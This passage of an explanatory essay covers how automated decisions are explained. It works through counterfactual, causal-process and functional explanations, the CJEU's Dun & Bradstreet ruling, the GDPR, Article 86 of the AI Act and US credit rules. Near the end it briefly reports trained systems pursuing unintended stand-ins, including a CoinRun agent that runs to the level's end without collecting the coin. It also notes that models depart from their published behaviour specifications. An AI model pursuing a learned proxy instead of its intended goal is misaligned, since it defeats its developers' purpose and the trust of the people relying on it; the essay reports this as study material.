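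Unlike scores for the importance of each input, a counterfactual can be checked by anyone with query access, who can enter the altered details and see whether the decision flips. But a single query can't confirm that no smaller change would also have flipped the decision, and the search can get stuck on an answer that is only the best among similar ones. Wachter and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result.

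### What would have kept the robot moving

We can work out by hand what would have kept the delivery robot from stopping. The tilted sensor added 0.4 m to the measured height of the bin 5 m away, and the robot stops if the total is more than 0.8 m, so a bin 0.4 m high or lower would not have stopped it. The robot also would not have stopped if it had needed 3 seconds or more to reach the bin. At its speed of 2 m/s, the bin would have to be at least 2 × 3 = 6 m away. At a distance of 5 m, the robot's speed would have to be at most 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67 m/s.

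The difference-making explanation is that the robot would not have stopped if the bin had been at most 0.4 m tall or at least 6 m away, or if the robot had been moving at 1.67 m/s or slower. This is true at the moment of the decision, but a householder who wants the robot to get past could easily misunderstand it, because only the shorter bin would have let the robot through. If the bin had been 6 m away, the robot would have driven on for an instant, come within 6 m and stopped. The lower speed would also only have delayed the stop.

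An automatic search could well pick one of the useless changes. Suppose the MAD is 0.3 m for the heights of objects the robot meets, 2 m for their distances and 0.2 m/s for the robot's speeds. Lowering the bin by 0.3 m then counts as 1, moving it 1 m farther away as 0.5, and slowing the robot by 0.33 m/s as about 1.7. The search would select moving the bin farther away, because that counts as the smallest change.

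Even the advice about height is incomplete. If a householder bought a 0.4 m bin, the robot might see it from 5.5 m away, measure it as 0.4 + 0.44 = 0.84 m and stop. A rule is safer, as Buijsman's account would suggest. At 2 m/s, the robot stops for a bin less than 6 m away if its height is more than 0.8 m minus 0.08 m for each metre of distance. Since 0.8 − 0.08 × 6 = 0.32, a bin of 0.32 m or lower would never stop it, though keeping the bin off the robot's path is still easier. In Watson and colleagues' preferred terms, a height of 0.32 m is sufficient for the robot to pass at this speed, whereas 0.4 m was sufficient only at 5 m or less.

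The rule also reveals a change that a search for the smallest change would miss. If the bin had first come into view 1.25 m away or nearer, the robot would have measured it as 0.8 m or less and kept going. The dispatcher should be suspicious of a robot that stops for a bin 5 m away but ignores the same bin at 1 m.

### What queries cannot reveal

If the dispatcher asked someone to test the robot at 2 m/s with bins of many heights, the results would look like this:

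| Distance to the bin | The robot stops if the bin is taller than |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.72 m |
| 2 m | 0.64 m |
| 3 m | 0.56 m |
| 4 m | 0.48 m |
| 5 m | 0.40 m |

The stopping height falls with distance. A tilted sensor would produce this pattern, but so would a deliberate safety margin. Engineers might choose a lower threshold for distant objects because sensors measure them less precisely.

Let h be the bin's height and d its distance, both in metres. A robot with the tilted sensor stops when h + 0.08d exceeds 0.8. A robot with a level sensor and a deliberate margin stops when h exceeds 0.8 − 0.08d. Moving 0.08d to the other side turns one condition into the other, so any bin that stops one robot would also stop the other at the same distance.

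The two programs for x² − y² give the same answers, and Zhou and Danks note that infinitely many other procedures would too. Queries can't distinguish systems that give the same output for every permitted input. Testers can usually try only some of those inputs, so they may also fail to distinguish systems that differ on the rest.

An affected person can often ignore this limit. The householder's bin has to be just as low whether the cause is a fault or a margin. The difference matters to the dispatcher, who has reason to recall the robot if its sensor is faulty but not if the margin is deliberate. The specification would rule out a deliberate margin, because it sets a threshold of 0.8 m at every distance. But it wouldn't show that the sensor was to blame, because a programming error that added 8 cm per metre would give the same table.

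What a tester can learn also depends on which part of the system they can query. A technician who can bypass the sensor and feed height readings into the software would find that the software stops the robot only when the reading is above 0.8 m, whatever the distance. The extra centimetres must then come from the sensor. Zhou and Danks think that methods for inferring causes indirectly might uncover some of a system's hidden process from outside. But such methods would need further assumptions about the inside, because more than one process could produce the same outputs.

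### When a true answer misleads

Finding a change that flips the decision is often easier than deciding which one to report. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. It refuses a poor black woman and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had been wealthier. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been white, and only from that explanation would she learn that she may have grounds to sue. The two explanations are equally accurate and simple, so a search based only on those qualities could return either, and the bank has an obvious reason to report the one about wealth.

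Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes an embarrassing one harder to hide but doesn't guarantee that it is included. In their law-school example, the search produced counterfactuals that changed race for both black students and for none of the three white students. A white student who saw only their own result would have had no sign that race affected the predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that an explanation that leaves out race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

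The black students' results illustrate a different problem, because nobody can act on advice to change race. One remedy is to keep such inputs fixed during the search, so that every answer is something the person could do, but this would also have hidden the network's bias. To check how the system treats people and also give advice, an explainer needs to run two searches, one over all the inputs and another over only those the person can change. Even the first search will miss a bias that works through a substitute. For example, a lender's system may use postcodes that are closely related to ethnicity but have no ethnicity field for the search to change.

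One cause can also mask another. Philosophers often discuss a case in which Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the glass, and Billy's flies through the gap. Without Suzy's throw, the window would still have broken a moment later. McDonnell describes a loan system with the same structure. It rejects an applicant because his employment contract is too short, but it would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity, having learned from biased records. If the lender mentions only the contract, the applicant may get a longer one and be refused again.

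McDonnell's remedy is to ask why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting him. A short contract can't be the whole answer, because a longer one would not have led to acceptance. The search by Wachter and colleagues makes the same contrast, since it looks for details that would produce the desired output. Here, both the contract and ethnicity would have to change. Someone who tests one input at a time would find that changing either one alone makes no difference, and might conclude that both are irrelevant. Testing inputs in pairs would reveal the problem but requires more tests. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and if three causes can mask one another, there are 1,140 groups of three to test.

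People with less dramatic problems also need to know how many obstacles they face. In another of McDonnell's examples, an applicant gets a smaller and more expensive loan than he hoped. He could reduce his outgoings, pay off a debt or extend his contract. It matters a lot to him whether one of these would be enough or he would have to do all three.

Even a complete list of the changes needed covers only what would change the system's output. This limit matters most when people might act on an explanation to protect their health. Wachter and colleagues also built a network that estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage, and asked what would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. As with a symptom that sways a diagnosis program, bringing her insulin to that level might change the score without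 changing her chance of getting diabetes.

The method treats inputs such as age, weight and number of pregnancies as if they were independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build. They add that people can use the results to look for mistakes in their records, and that these mistakes don't follow the causal relations between the inputs. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might also need a causal model of the patient.

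A loan applicant may be content just to change the lender's decision. If the lender's system favours people with several bank accounts, opening another account could get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. Once enough applicants do this, the number of accounts will predict risk less well, and the lender will have good reason to stop using it.

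## What the law requires for people refused by an automated decision

A lender that expects applicants to open spare accounts has a motive to keep its criteria secret. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits how much a lender can withhold. People subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), decided on 27 February 2025.

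### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

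It had sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the CJEU, this information showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, concluded that the company had done enough, although the company had sent CK nothing more. She challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the company had to give her. The court appointed an expert and asked the CJEU a series of questions.

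The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, describes the CJEU's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether someone gets a contract, so a scoring company can't avoid the right by leaving the final decision to its customers.

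### What the expert wanted and what the Court required

The expert listed the minimum that CK should receive, including enough information to check the company's account for herself.

| What the expert wanted disclosed | What CK could do with it | What the CJEU held |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex | Spot mistakes | She must be able to understand which data the company used |
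| The mathematical formula | Recalculate her score | A complex formula alone is not an explanation |
| The value she received for each factor | See what lowered her score | No separate ruling |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | See how far a detail would have to change | Stating the effect of different data may be enough |
| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that the rule was applied consistently | Other people's data go to an authority or court, which decides what she may see |

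With the formula, the values and the intervals, CK could have retraced the whole calculation. This would have been close to a causal-process explanation, and the Vienna court believed that no one could verify what the company said with less information.

The CJEU started from what people need the information for. The GDPR gives them the right to contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation". Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company can't just send a complex formula or describe every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

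Paragraph 62 suggests a simpler explanation, though the CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough for CK. The company could tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a difference-making explanation, and the wording requires it to give the extent of the change. "An income £15,000 higher would have led to approval" does this, whereas "a higher income would have helped" doesn't.

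The Court also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. This seems to conflict with the European Commission's web page *AI Act*, which justifies newer legislation partly on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The conflict is smaller if the company only has to provide a difference-making explanation, because a lender that can't trace the internal steps of a deep network can still rerun it with altered data and report what changes.

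But CK couldn't query the system, so she couldn't test such an answer and would have to trust the company. With the expert's list, she wouldn't have needed to. Under the judgment, CK can check that her personal data are correct and obtain the credit profile that the company actually sent to the phone operator, but the Court did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself.

### The procedure "actually applied"

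A company could comply with paragraph 62 and still mislead someone by basing its answer on a procedure it didn't use for the decision. The CJEU guards against this in paragraph 58, which entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court arrived at this wording partly by comparing language versions of the GDPR. The English text says "logic", the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the Court took the law to cover both procedure and principles.

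Suppose a scoring company rates people from 0 to 100 on four factors and approves anyone with an overall score of at least 50. One woman gets 90, 80 and 85 on the first three factors and 20 for her address. With equal weighting, her score is the average:

(90 + 80 + 85 + 20) ÷ 4 = 68.75

She passes comfortably. But if the address in fact counts for 70% of the score and the other factors for 10% each, the result is:

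0.1 × (90 + 80 + 85) + 0.7 × 20 = 39.5

The company refuses her. An address rating of 35 would have brought her score to exactly 50, so the correct difference-making explanation is that she would have passed with a rating of 35 or more. This would confuse someone who believed the statement about equal weighting, because under that rule she had already passed.

CK was in a similar position, although it isn't clear from the judgment how the company calculated her real score. If the Vienna court establishes that the result the company sent her differed from the result of the actual profiling, paragraph 65 requires the company to explain the difference. Telling her what would have changed the refusal wouldn't explain it. The company would also have to say how it produced the real result, in enough detail for her to see why "equal weighting" gave a different one.

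This part of the ruling comes closest to causal-process explanation, but only in outline. In the invented example, it would be enough to tell the woman that her address counted for most of the score, without describing the program's internal states. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, similarly describes the duty as making clear which data the company used and how.

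The law is less clear on whether people can find out why a company chose its criteria. The CJEU cites EU guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching a decision. Because of the "or", a lender could argue that naming the criterion is enough. That would not help someone like Taylor's mortgage applicant, who wanted to know why her loan history counted at all. She could reply that the Court wants people to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it, and that she can't contest a criterion without knowing its purpose. Her argument fits the aim of the judgment better, but the Court did not have to settle the point.

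### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion, because a data protection authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

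EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Even then, the company must not refuse all information in order to protect the formula.

This fits Zhou and Danks's view of trade secrets, but CK's case complicates it a little. Although she didn't need the formula to understand her refusal, someone had to see it, or something close to it, to check whether the company's account was true. An authority or court can do that without publishing the formula, but it needs the kind of information an engineer would use.

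The procedure is slow, however. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long, so most will have to rely on the explanation the company chooses to send.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a second right. *Article 86* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

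The right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that the list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, marking exams, and pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't include biometric verification, so an airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph would not normally be covered.

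Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't. At Zednik's bank, a back-office employee sees a risk score and then decides on the loan. If she really examines each case and is free to depart from the score, the decision may not be solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this covers, in principle, any kind of use that can substantially influence the result. They also argue that a deployer can't avoid Article 86 by saying that it used a high-risk system only for some minor task.

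Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The SCHUFA ruling brought many credit scores under the GDPR, so Wendehorst and Dorffner think much of the need for a separate right had disappeared by the time the Act became law.

Of the three kinds of explanation, functional explanation is closest to describing the "role of the AI system". A bank would have to say how it used the score, for instance to reject applicants outright or to decide which applications an employee should read closely. The "main elements of the decision" could include the factors that made the difference, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to say what would have changed the outcome. The Act's preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A bank that described the role of its score but not why it refused the applicant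 would be unlikely to give them that basis.

In C-245/25, a case before the CJEU, the referring court asks whether a company satisfies Article 86 if an expert has verified the system's result using professional skill and experience (question as reproduced by EU Law Radar). Such a check may be good evidence that the result is right, but it doesn't tell the affected person what part the system played or what the decision was based on. It is therefore hard to see how it could count as the explanation that Article 86 describes.

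### Whether the 2026 delay affects Article 86

Formally, Article 86 of the AI Act already applies, even though the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. It doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date for everything it doesn't list as an exception.

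Someone refused a loan in December 2026 may still be unable to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed sections of the Act include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender can argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring regardless of when the classification rules take effect.

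Her bigger problem is another amendment in the same regulation. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators include deployers, such as lenders. Read literally, the amendment exempts every lender that uses a scoring system today, and a private lender that installs one in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could remain exempt indefinitely. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they change nothing.

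Until a court reads this exemption more narrowly, a lender has the stronger case for relying on it, because its text refers to the whole Act except the prohibited practices. The argument for a narrower reading is that the regulation's preamble presents the exemption as a way for suppliers to go on selling an unchanged design without new certification, and a bank doesn't have to redesign its system to explain a decision.

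Early litigation is unlikely to clarify Article 86 much. In C-806/24, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the customer relied on Article 86 to challenge the company's automatic calculation of fees, and that the Bulgarian court referred 17 questions. Billing doesn't obviously fall within any Annex III area. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, concluded in May that neither this case nor C-245/25 could yet succeed under Article 86.

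For now, the GDPR gives people in the EU a firmer basis than the AI Act for demanding an explanation. The 2026 regulation states that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, so the delay doesn't change CK's rights.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies whether a program or a person made the decision.

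Regulation B requires a lender to give the actual reasons for a refusal, much as the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders can't use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for not giving reasons. The statement interpreted existing law, so the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on it.

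The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways of choosing the reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who reached the pass mark or scored slightly above it. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
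|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 17 | None |
| Total | 85 | 101 | |

The main reason for the refusal is her short credit history. But if she had scored the average 24 points for it, her total would have been 99, and the lender would still have refused her. With average points for both credit history and debts, she would have had 102 and passed.

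These reasons come closest to difference-making explanation, but they can identify the factors that hurt the applicant most without showing how much each would have to change or whether changing one would be enough. That information is what makes a difference-making explanation useful, and an answer of the kind the CJEU describes in paragraph 62 would include it.

Under the commentary, a lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but it must disclose the factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender could therefore have met its duty to give reasons under US law by telling Taylor's mortgage applicant only that her loan history was too short, and she would still not know whether loan history was a fair test.

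## Explaining by purpose and conditions of use

If Taylor's mortgage applicant asked why loan history counts, the lender might reply that it uses loan history to predict how reliably people repay, and that the prediction is poor for people who have never needed to borrow. This functional explanation would give her grounds to challenge the decision. It also depends on a claim about what loan history is for, and philosophers disagree about what makes such claims true.

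### What gives a thing a function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both are effects of the heart, but only pumping is its function, and a theory of function has to explain why.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make noise, but that effect doesn't explain why animals have them. The same test works for things that people make. A kitchen has a smoke alarm because the alarm warns of fire. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later work as refining its idea, although several of the philosophers involved resisted that description.

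Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), instead defines a part's function by what the part contributes to the abilities of a larger system. Each worker on an assembly line can do many things, but a worker's function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. In general, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of how the whole system does G, if the part can do F and the explanation correctly relies on this. Relative to the usual explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen, the heart's function is to pump, while relative to an explanation of the noises a body makes, it might be to thump, though Cummins thinks such an explanation has little point. Explaining by function is most worthwhile when simple parts, organised in a complicated way, produce an ability very different from their own, as when a machine that stores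 ones and zeros solves logic problems.

Cummins also objected that hearts aren't there because they pump blood, unless "because" has a special sense that Wright never explained. Later defenders of Wright's approach reply that natural selection supplies that sense. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce, and that is why today's animals have hearts.

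The theories differ most over things that don't work. Under Wright's theory, a smoke alarm with a dead sensor still has the function of warning of fire, which is why we can call it broken. Under Cummins's theory, a part has a function only if it can perform it. Cummins accepts that people sometimes describe a thing's function by its designer's intentions, but he leaves intentions out of his theory, partly because a thing's real function may differ from its intended one. Complex computers were one of his examples in 1975.

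A person who relies on a system needs Wright's kind of information, about what the system is for, to recognise a fault. She also needs Cummins's kind, about what the system can actually do. The developers' specification is evidence of the system's purpose, but only tests can establish what it can do.

### Predicting a machine from its design or its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, that people use to predict what things will do. As Zerilli (2022) recounts in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. This works for everything but is usually far too laborious. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will behave as designed. To predict what a chainsaw will do, a diagram of its moving parts is more useful than fundamental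 physics.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best few. She doesn't have to suppose that the computer really wants anything.

Edoardo Datteri (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2026) applies the idea to a robot vacuum cleaner. Its battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, where its docking station is. Its owner concludes that it "wants" to recharge, remembers leaving a bin in front of the docking station, and moves the bin. Datteri points out that she has also assumed that the robot will act rationally, and that people can make one assumption without the other. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting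 her but doubt that it will act sensibly and stop. Many experiments on how people think about robots test only whether people attribute beliefs and desires to them, so the results can't show what people expect the robots to do.

Functional explanation mostly uses the design stance. The intentional stance is quicker, but it leaves out the conditions in which a system works. An owner who is told that a vacuum cleaner "wants to recharge" doesn't learn that its sensors might mistake a black carpet for the edge of a staircase. The design stance, however, fails when something is broken. Anyone who had read the delivery robot's specification would have wrongly predicted that it would carry on past the 0.7 m bin.

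### What a user has to know

According to Zhou and Danks, a user who knows a system's function knows how to interpret its output and when to rely on it. For example, a match from face recognition software might mean that two photographs probably show the same person, or only that nobody else in the database looks more like the photograph. In the second case, the software will name someone even when the right person isn't in the database.

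Zhou and Danks argue that this knowledge supports a richer kind of trust than a record of reliability does. The record shows how often the system was right, but someone who has nothing else can't tell whether a new case is like the ones in the record. Suppose the developers tested the software on 9,000 photographs taken by day and 1,000 taken at night. It got 99% of the daytime photographs right and 60% of the others:

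8,910 + 600 = 9,510 out of 10,000, or 95.1%

A guard who works nights and knows only the overall figure will expect about one mistake in every 20 matches. She will get eight.

Separate figures for day and night would solve her problem, but no set of tests covers every condition. She may have to decide whether to trust a match between a ten-year-old and a photograph of a four-year-old taken six years earlier. If the developers never tested such matches, she has no figure to consult. But if she knows they built the software to compare adults with recent passport photographs, she has a good reason not to rely on the match.

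### What developers have to supply

Zhou and Danks expect functional explanations to be easy to produce, because design documents should already describe the intended functions and contexts of use. Someone may have to put these descriptions into plainer language, but developers usually know in advance who the users will be. This expectation assumes that the developers tested the system properly and kept good records.

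Developers should state the intended purpose precisely enough to rule something out. "Improves road safety" fits almost any behaviour. A driver who reads that the system "warns a driver who drifts out of a marked lane at more than 60 km/h" can work out that she shouldn't expect a warning on an unmarked road.

Test results should include the conditions tested and the number of tests in each. Suppose an airport gate correctly admitted all 30 wheelchair users who tried it. A gate that wrongly refused one in ten would still have a 4% chance of admitting all 30, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. To rule out a 1% failure rate about as confidently, the developers would need roughly 300 successes in a row.

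The user needs to know how to recognise each known failure and what to do about it. "Accuracy falls in low light" is less useful to airport staff than "after dusk the gate refuses about one genuine traveller in five, so have someone check passports by hand".

The developers should also list the uses they exclude and give their reasons. They may have found that the system fails at a task, or they may never have tested it on that task. In an emergency, a doctor with no better tool might reasonably risk an untested use, but not one that the developers know to be dangerous.

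### Manuals, driving conditions and behaviour specifications

In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to put much of this in the instructions for use they give to the organisations that deploy them. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people and information that helps deployers interpret its output.

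The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A recruiter should be able to learn from the software's instructions whether a score of 70 means an applicant has a 70% chance of doing the job well or ranks above 70% of the other applicants.

Article 13, one of the rules the EU has postponed, benefits deployers rather than the people their systems affect. This fits Zhou and Danks's division, but a rejected applicant would also need to see the software's instructions if they suspected that the employer had used it for a job it wasn't built to assess.

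Developers of self-driving vehicles declare an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The first version of UN Regulation No. 157, which sets international rules for automated lane keeping, covered speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver can check conditions like these by looking at the road and the speedometer, but can't easily tell whether dirt is covering a sensor. The vehicle therefore has to detect the dirt and signal the driver to take over.

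A language model has too many uses for anyone to list the right conditions for each. Some developers instead publish a behaviour specification, which describes how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from companies that build products with the model, and then instructions from users.

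Suppose an airline's chatbot refuses to help a passenger with his homework. The functional explanation is that the airline limited the chatbot to questions about flights and the developers want the model to respect such limits. To give this explanation, someone needs the developers' published specification and the airline's instructions, which passengers usually can't see.

A behaviour specification describes how developers intend a model to behave. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A user deciding when to rely on a model therefore also needs test results that show how often it departs from the specification, and in what kinds of conversation.

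### What the delivery robot is for

Suppose the delivery robot's design documents, unlike its specification, explain why it should stop for objects taller than 0.8 m. The robot steers round most obstacles, but it should stop for people because they may step into its path. It can't recognise people, so the developers used height as a stand-in.

This table compares what the robot should do, given its purpose and specification, with what it does while its sensor is tilted. Each object is 5 m ahead and the robot is travelling at 2 m/s.

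| Object | Purpose | Specification | Robot with the tilted sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.7 m | Stop | Stop | Stops |
| Bin, 1.1 m | Steer round | Stop | Stops |
| Bin, 0.7 m | Steer round | Steer round | Stops |
| Small child, 0.75 m | Stop | Steer round | Stops |

The robot broke its specification when it stopped for the 0.7 m bin. Stopping for the 1.1 m bin would be a nuisance but not a fault, because the robot can use only height to decide when to stop. The small child is a more serious problem, because a robot that followed its specification perfectly would not stop for her.

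The robot currently stops for her only because the tilted sensor measures her as 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15 m tall. Leveling the sensor will bring the robot back within its specification but make it more dangerous to small children. Neither a list of the changes that would have prevented the stop nor a description of the tilt would warn the dispatcher about this, because neither includes the stopping rule's purpose.

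A functional explanation for the dispatcher could therefore read: "The robot stops to avoid hitting people, but it detects them only by their height. Expect it to stop for bins and other objects taller than 0.8 m. Do not rely on it to stop for small children or for anyone lying on the ground, and do not send it past nurseries or playgrounds. It should not stop for a 0.7 m bin. If it does, take it out of service and report a fault."

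### When a model has learned something else

The robot's developers chose height as a stand-in and wrote it down, but a model can learn a stand-in that nobody chose. Suppose the developers replace the height rule with a model trained to recognise people in videos of pavements. If almost everyone in the videos was walking, the model may have learned to detect walking and could miss a man sitting on a kerb, even though the specification would still require the robot to stop for people.

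Ribeiro and colleagues produced a real counterpart to the story about tanks and the weather. As Zerilli recounts, their image classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The researchers had chosen the training photographs to produce this fault, so we can't infer from the example how common such faults are, but it does show why ordinary tests miss them. If every wolf is pictured in snow and no husky is, a snow detector gives the same answers as a wolf detector.

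Systems that act can go wrong in the same way. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran to the end without collecting it. The program still dodged obstacles skilfully, so it had not simply lost its ability to play in the new surroundings.

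A model can learn exactly what its developers trained it to predict and still be unsuitable for its intended use. In another of Zerilli's examples, a system finds that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. The prediction is accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide which patients to send home would deprive those with asthma of the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

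Wright's theory has the awkward result that the part of the wolf classifier that detects snow has a function, even though the developers never wanted it to detect snow. Training kept that part because detecting snow helped the network label the training photographs correctly. Cummins requires that a system actually be able to do what its function describes, which is a safer guide for users. The developers can say they meant the classifier to recognise wolves, but they can't say it is able to until someone has tested it on wolves in grass and huskies in snow.

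This weakens Zhou and Danks's argument that knowing the function helps with new cases. The guard was right to distrust the match with the child's photograph, because the case fell outside the software's stated purpose. But the fact that a new case falls within a learned model's purpose is only a weak reason for confidence unless the developers have tested the model on cases where the purpose and its likely stand-ins would lead to different results. For the retrained robot, an honest explanation would state the developers' intention separately from the test results: "We trained it to stop for people. In tests it stopped for 490 of 500 people who were walking and 31 of 50 who were sitting."

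### Can an explanation method reveal a system's reasons?

If the classifier relied on snow, it is natural to call the snow its reason for answering "wolf". Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone took to support an action, from normative reasons, which actually support it. A woman who takes an umbrella because she misread the forecast has a motivating reason, even if nothing about the weather supports her choice. The dispute is over whether explanation methods can reveal motivating reasons in a machine.

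Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often all we need to judge whether an automated decision was justified. The classifier "believed" that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason. Zerilli claims only that something in the network plays a role similar to a belief when we interpret and predict its behaviour, not that the network literally has beliefs.

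Zerilli argues partly by comparing autonomous systems with people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know which considerations decided the vote, and they don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Brains are also too complex to trace a decision through, so Zerilli sees little reason to demand more of a machine that does a person's job. The explanation must be brief and let people predict the system's decisions at least as well as they can predict human decision-makers' decisions from their stated reasons. Zerilli accepts that preventing or repairing a malfunction requires a deeper explanation.

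Baum and colleagues take the same side, according to Graff (2025), who criticizes them in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Reasons seem especially useful when a person and a system disagree. Suppose a manager ranks a job applicant among the best three and the company's software does not. If the software relied on her limited work experience, the manager can check her CV. If it relied on a pattern of people with her qualifications soon leaving, he has to decide how much that matters for this job. Without the reasons, he can only guess whether to trust the software or himself. A counterfactual such as "She would have made the list without her second degree" might not be enough, because it leaves open whether the degree counted against her or made some other qualification count for less.

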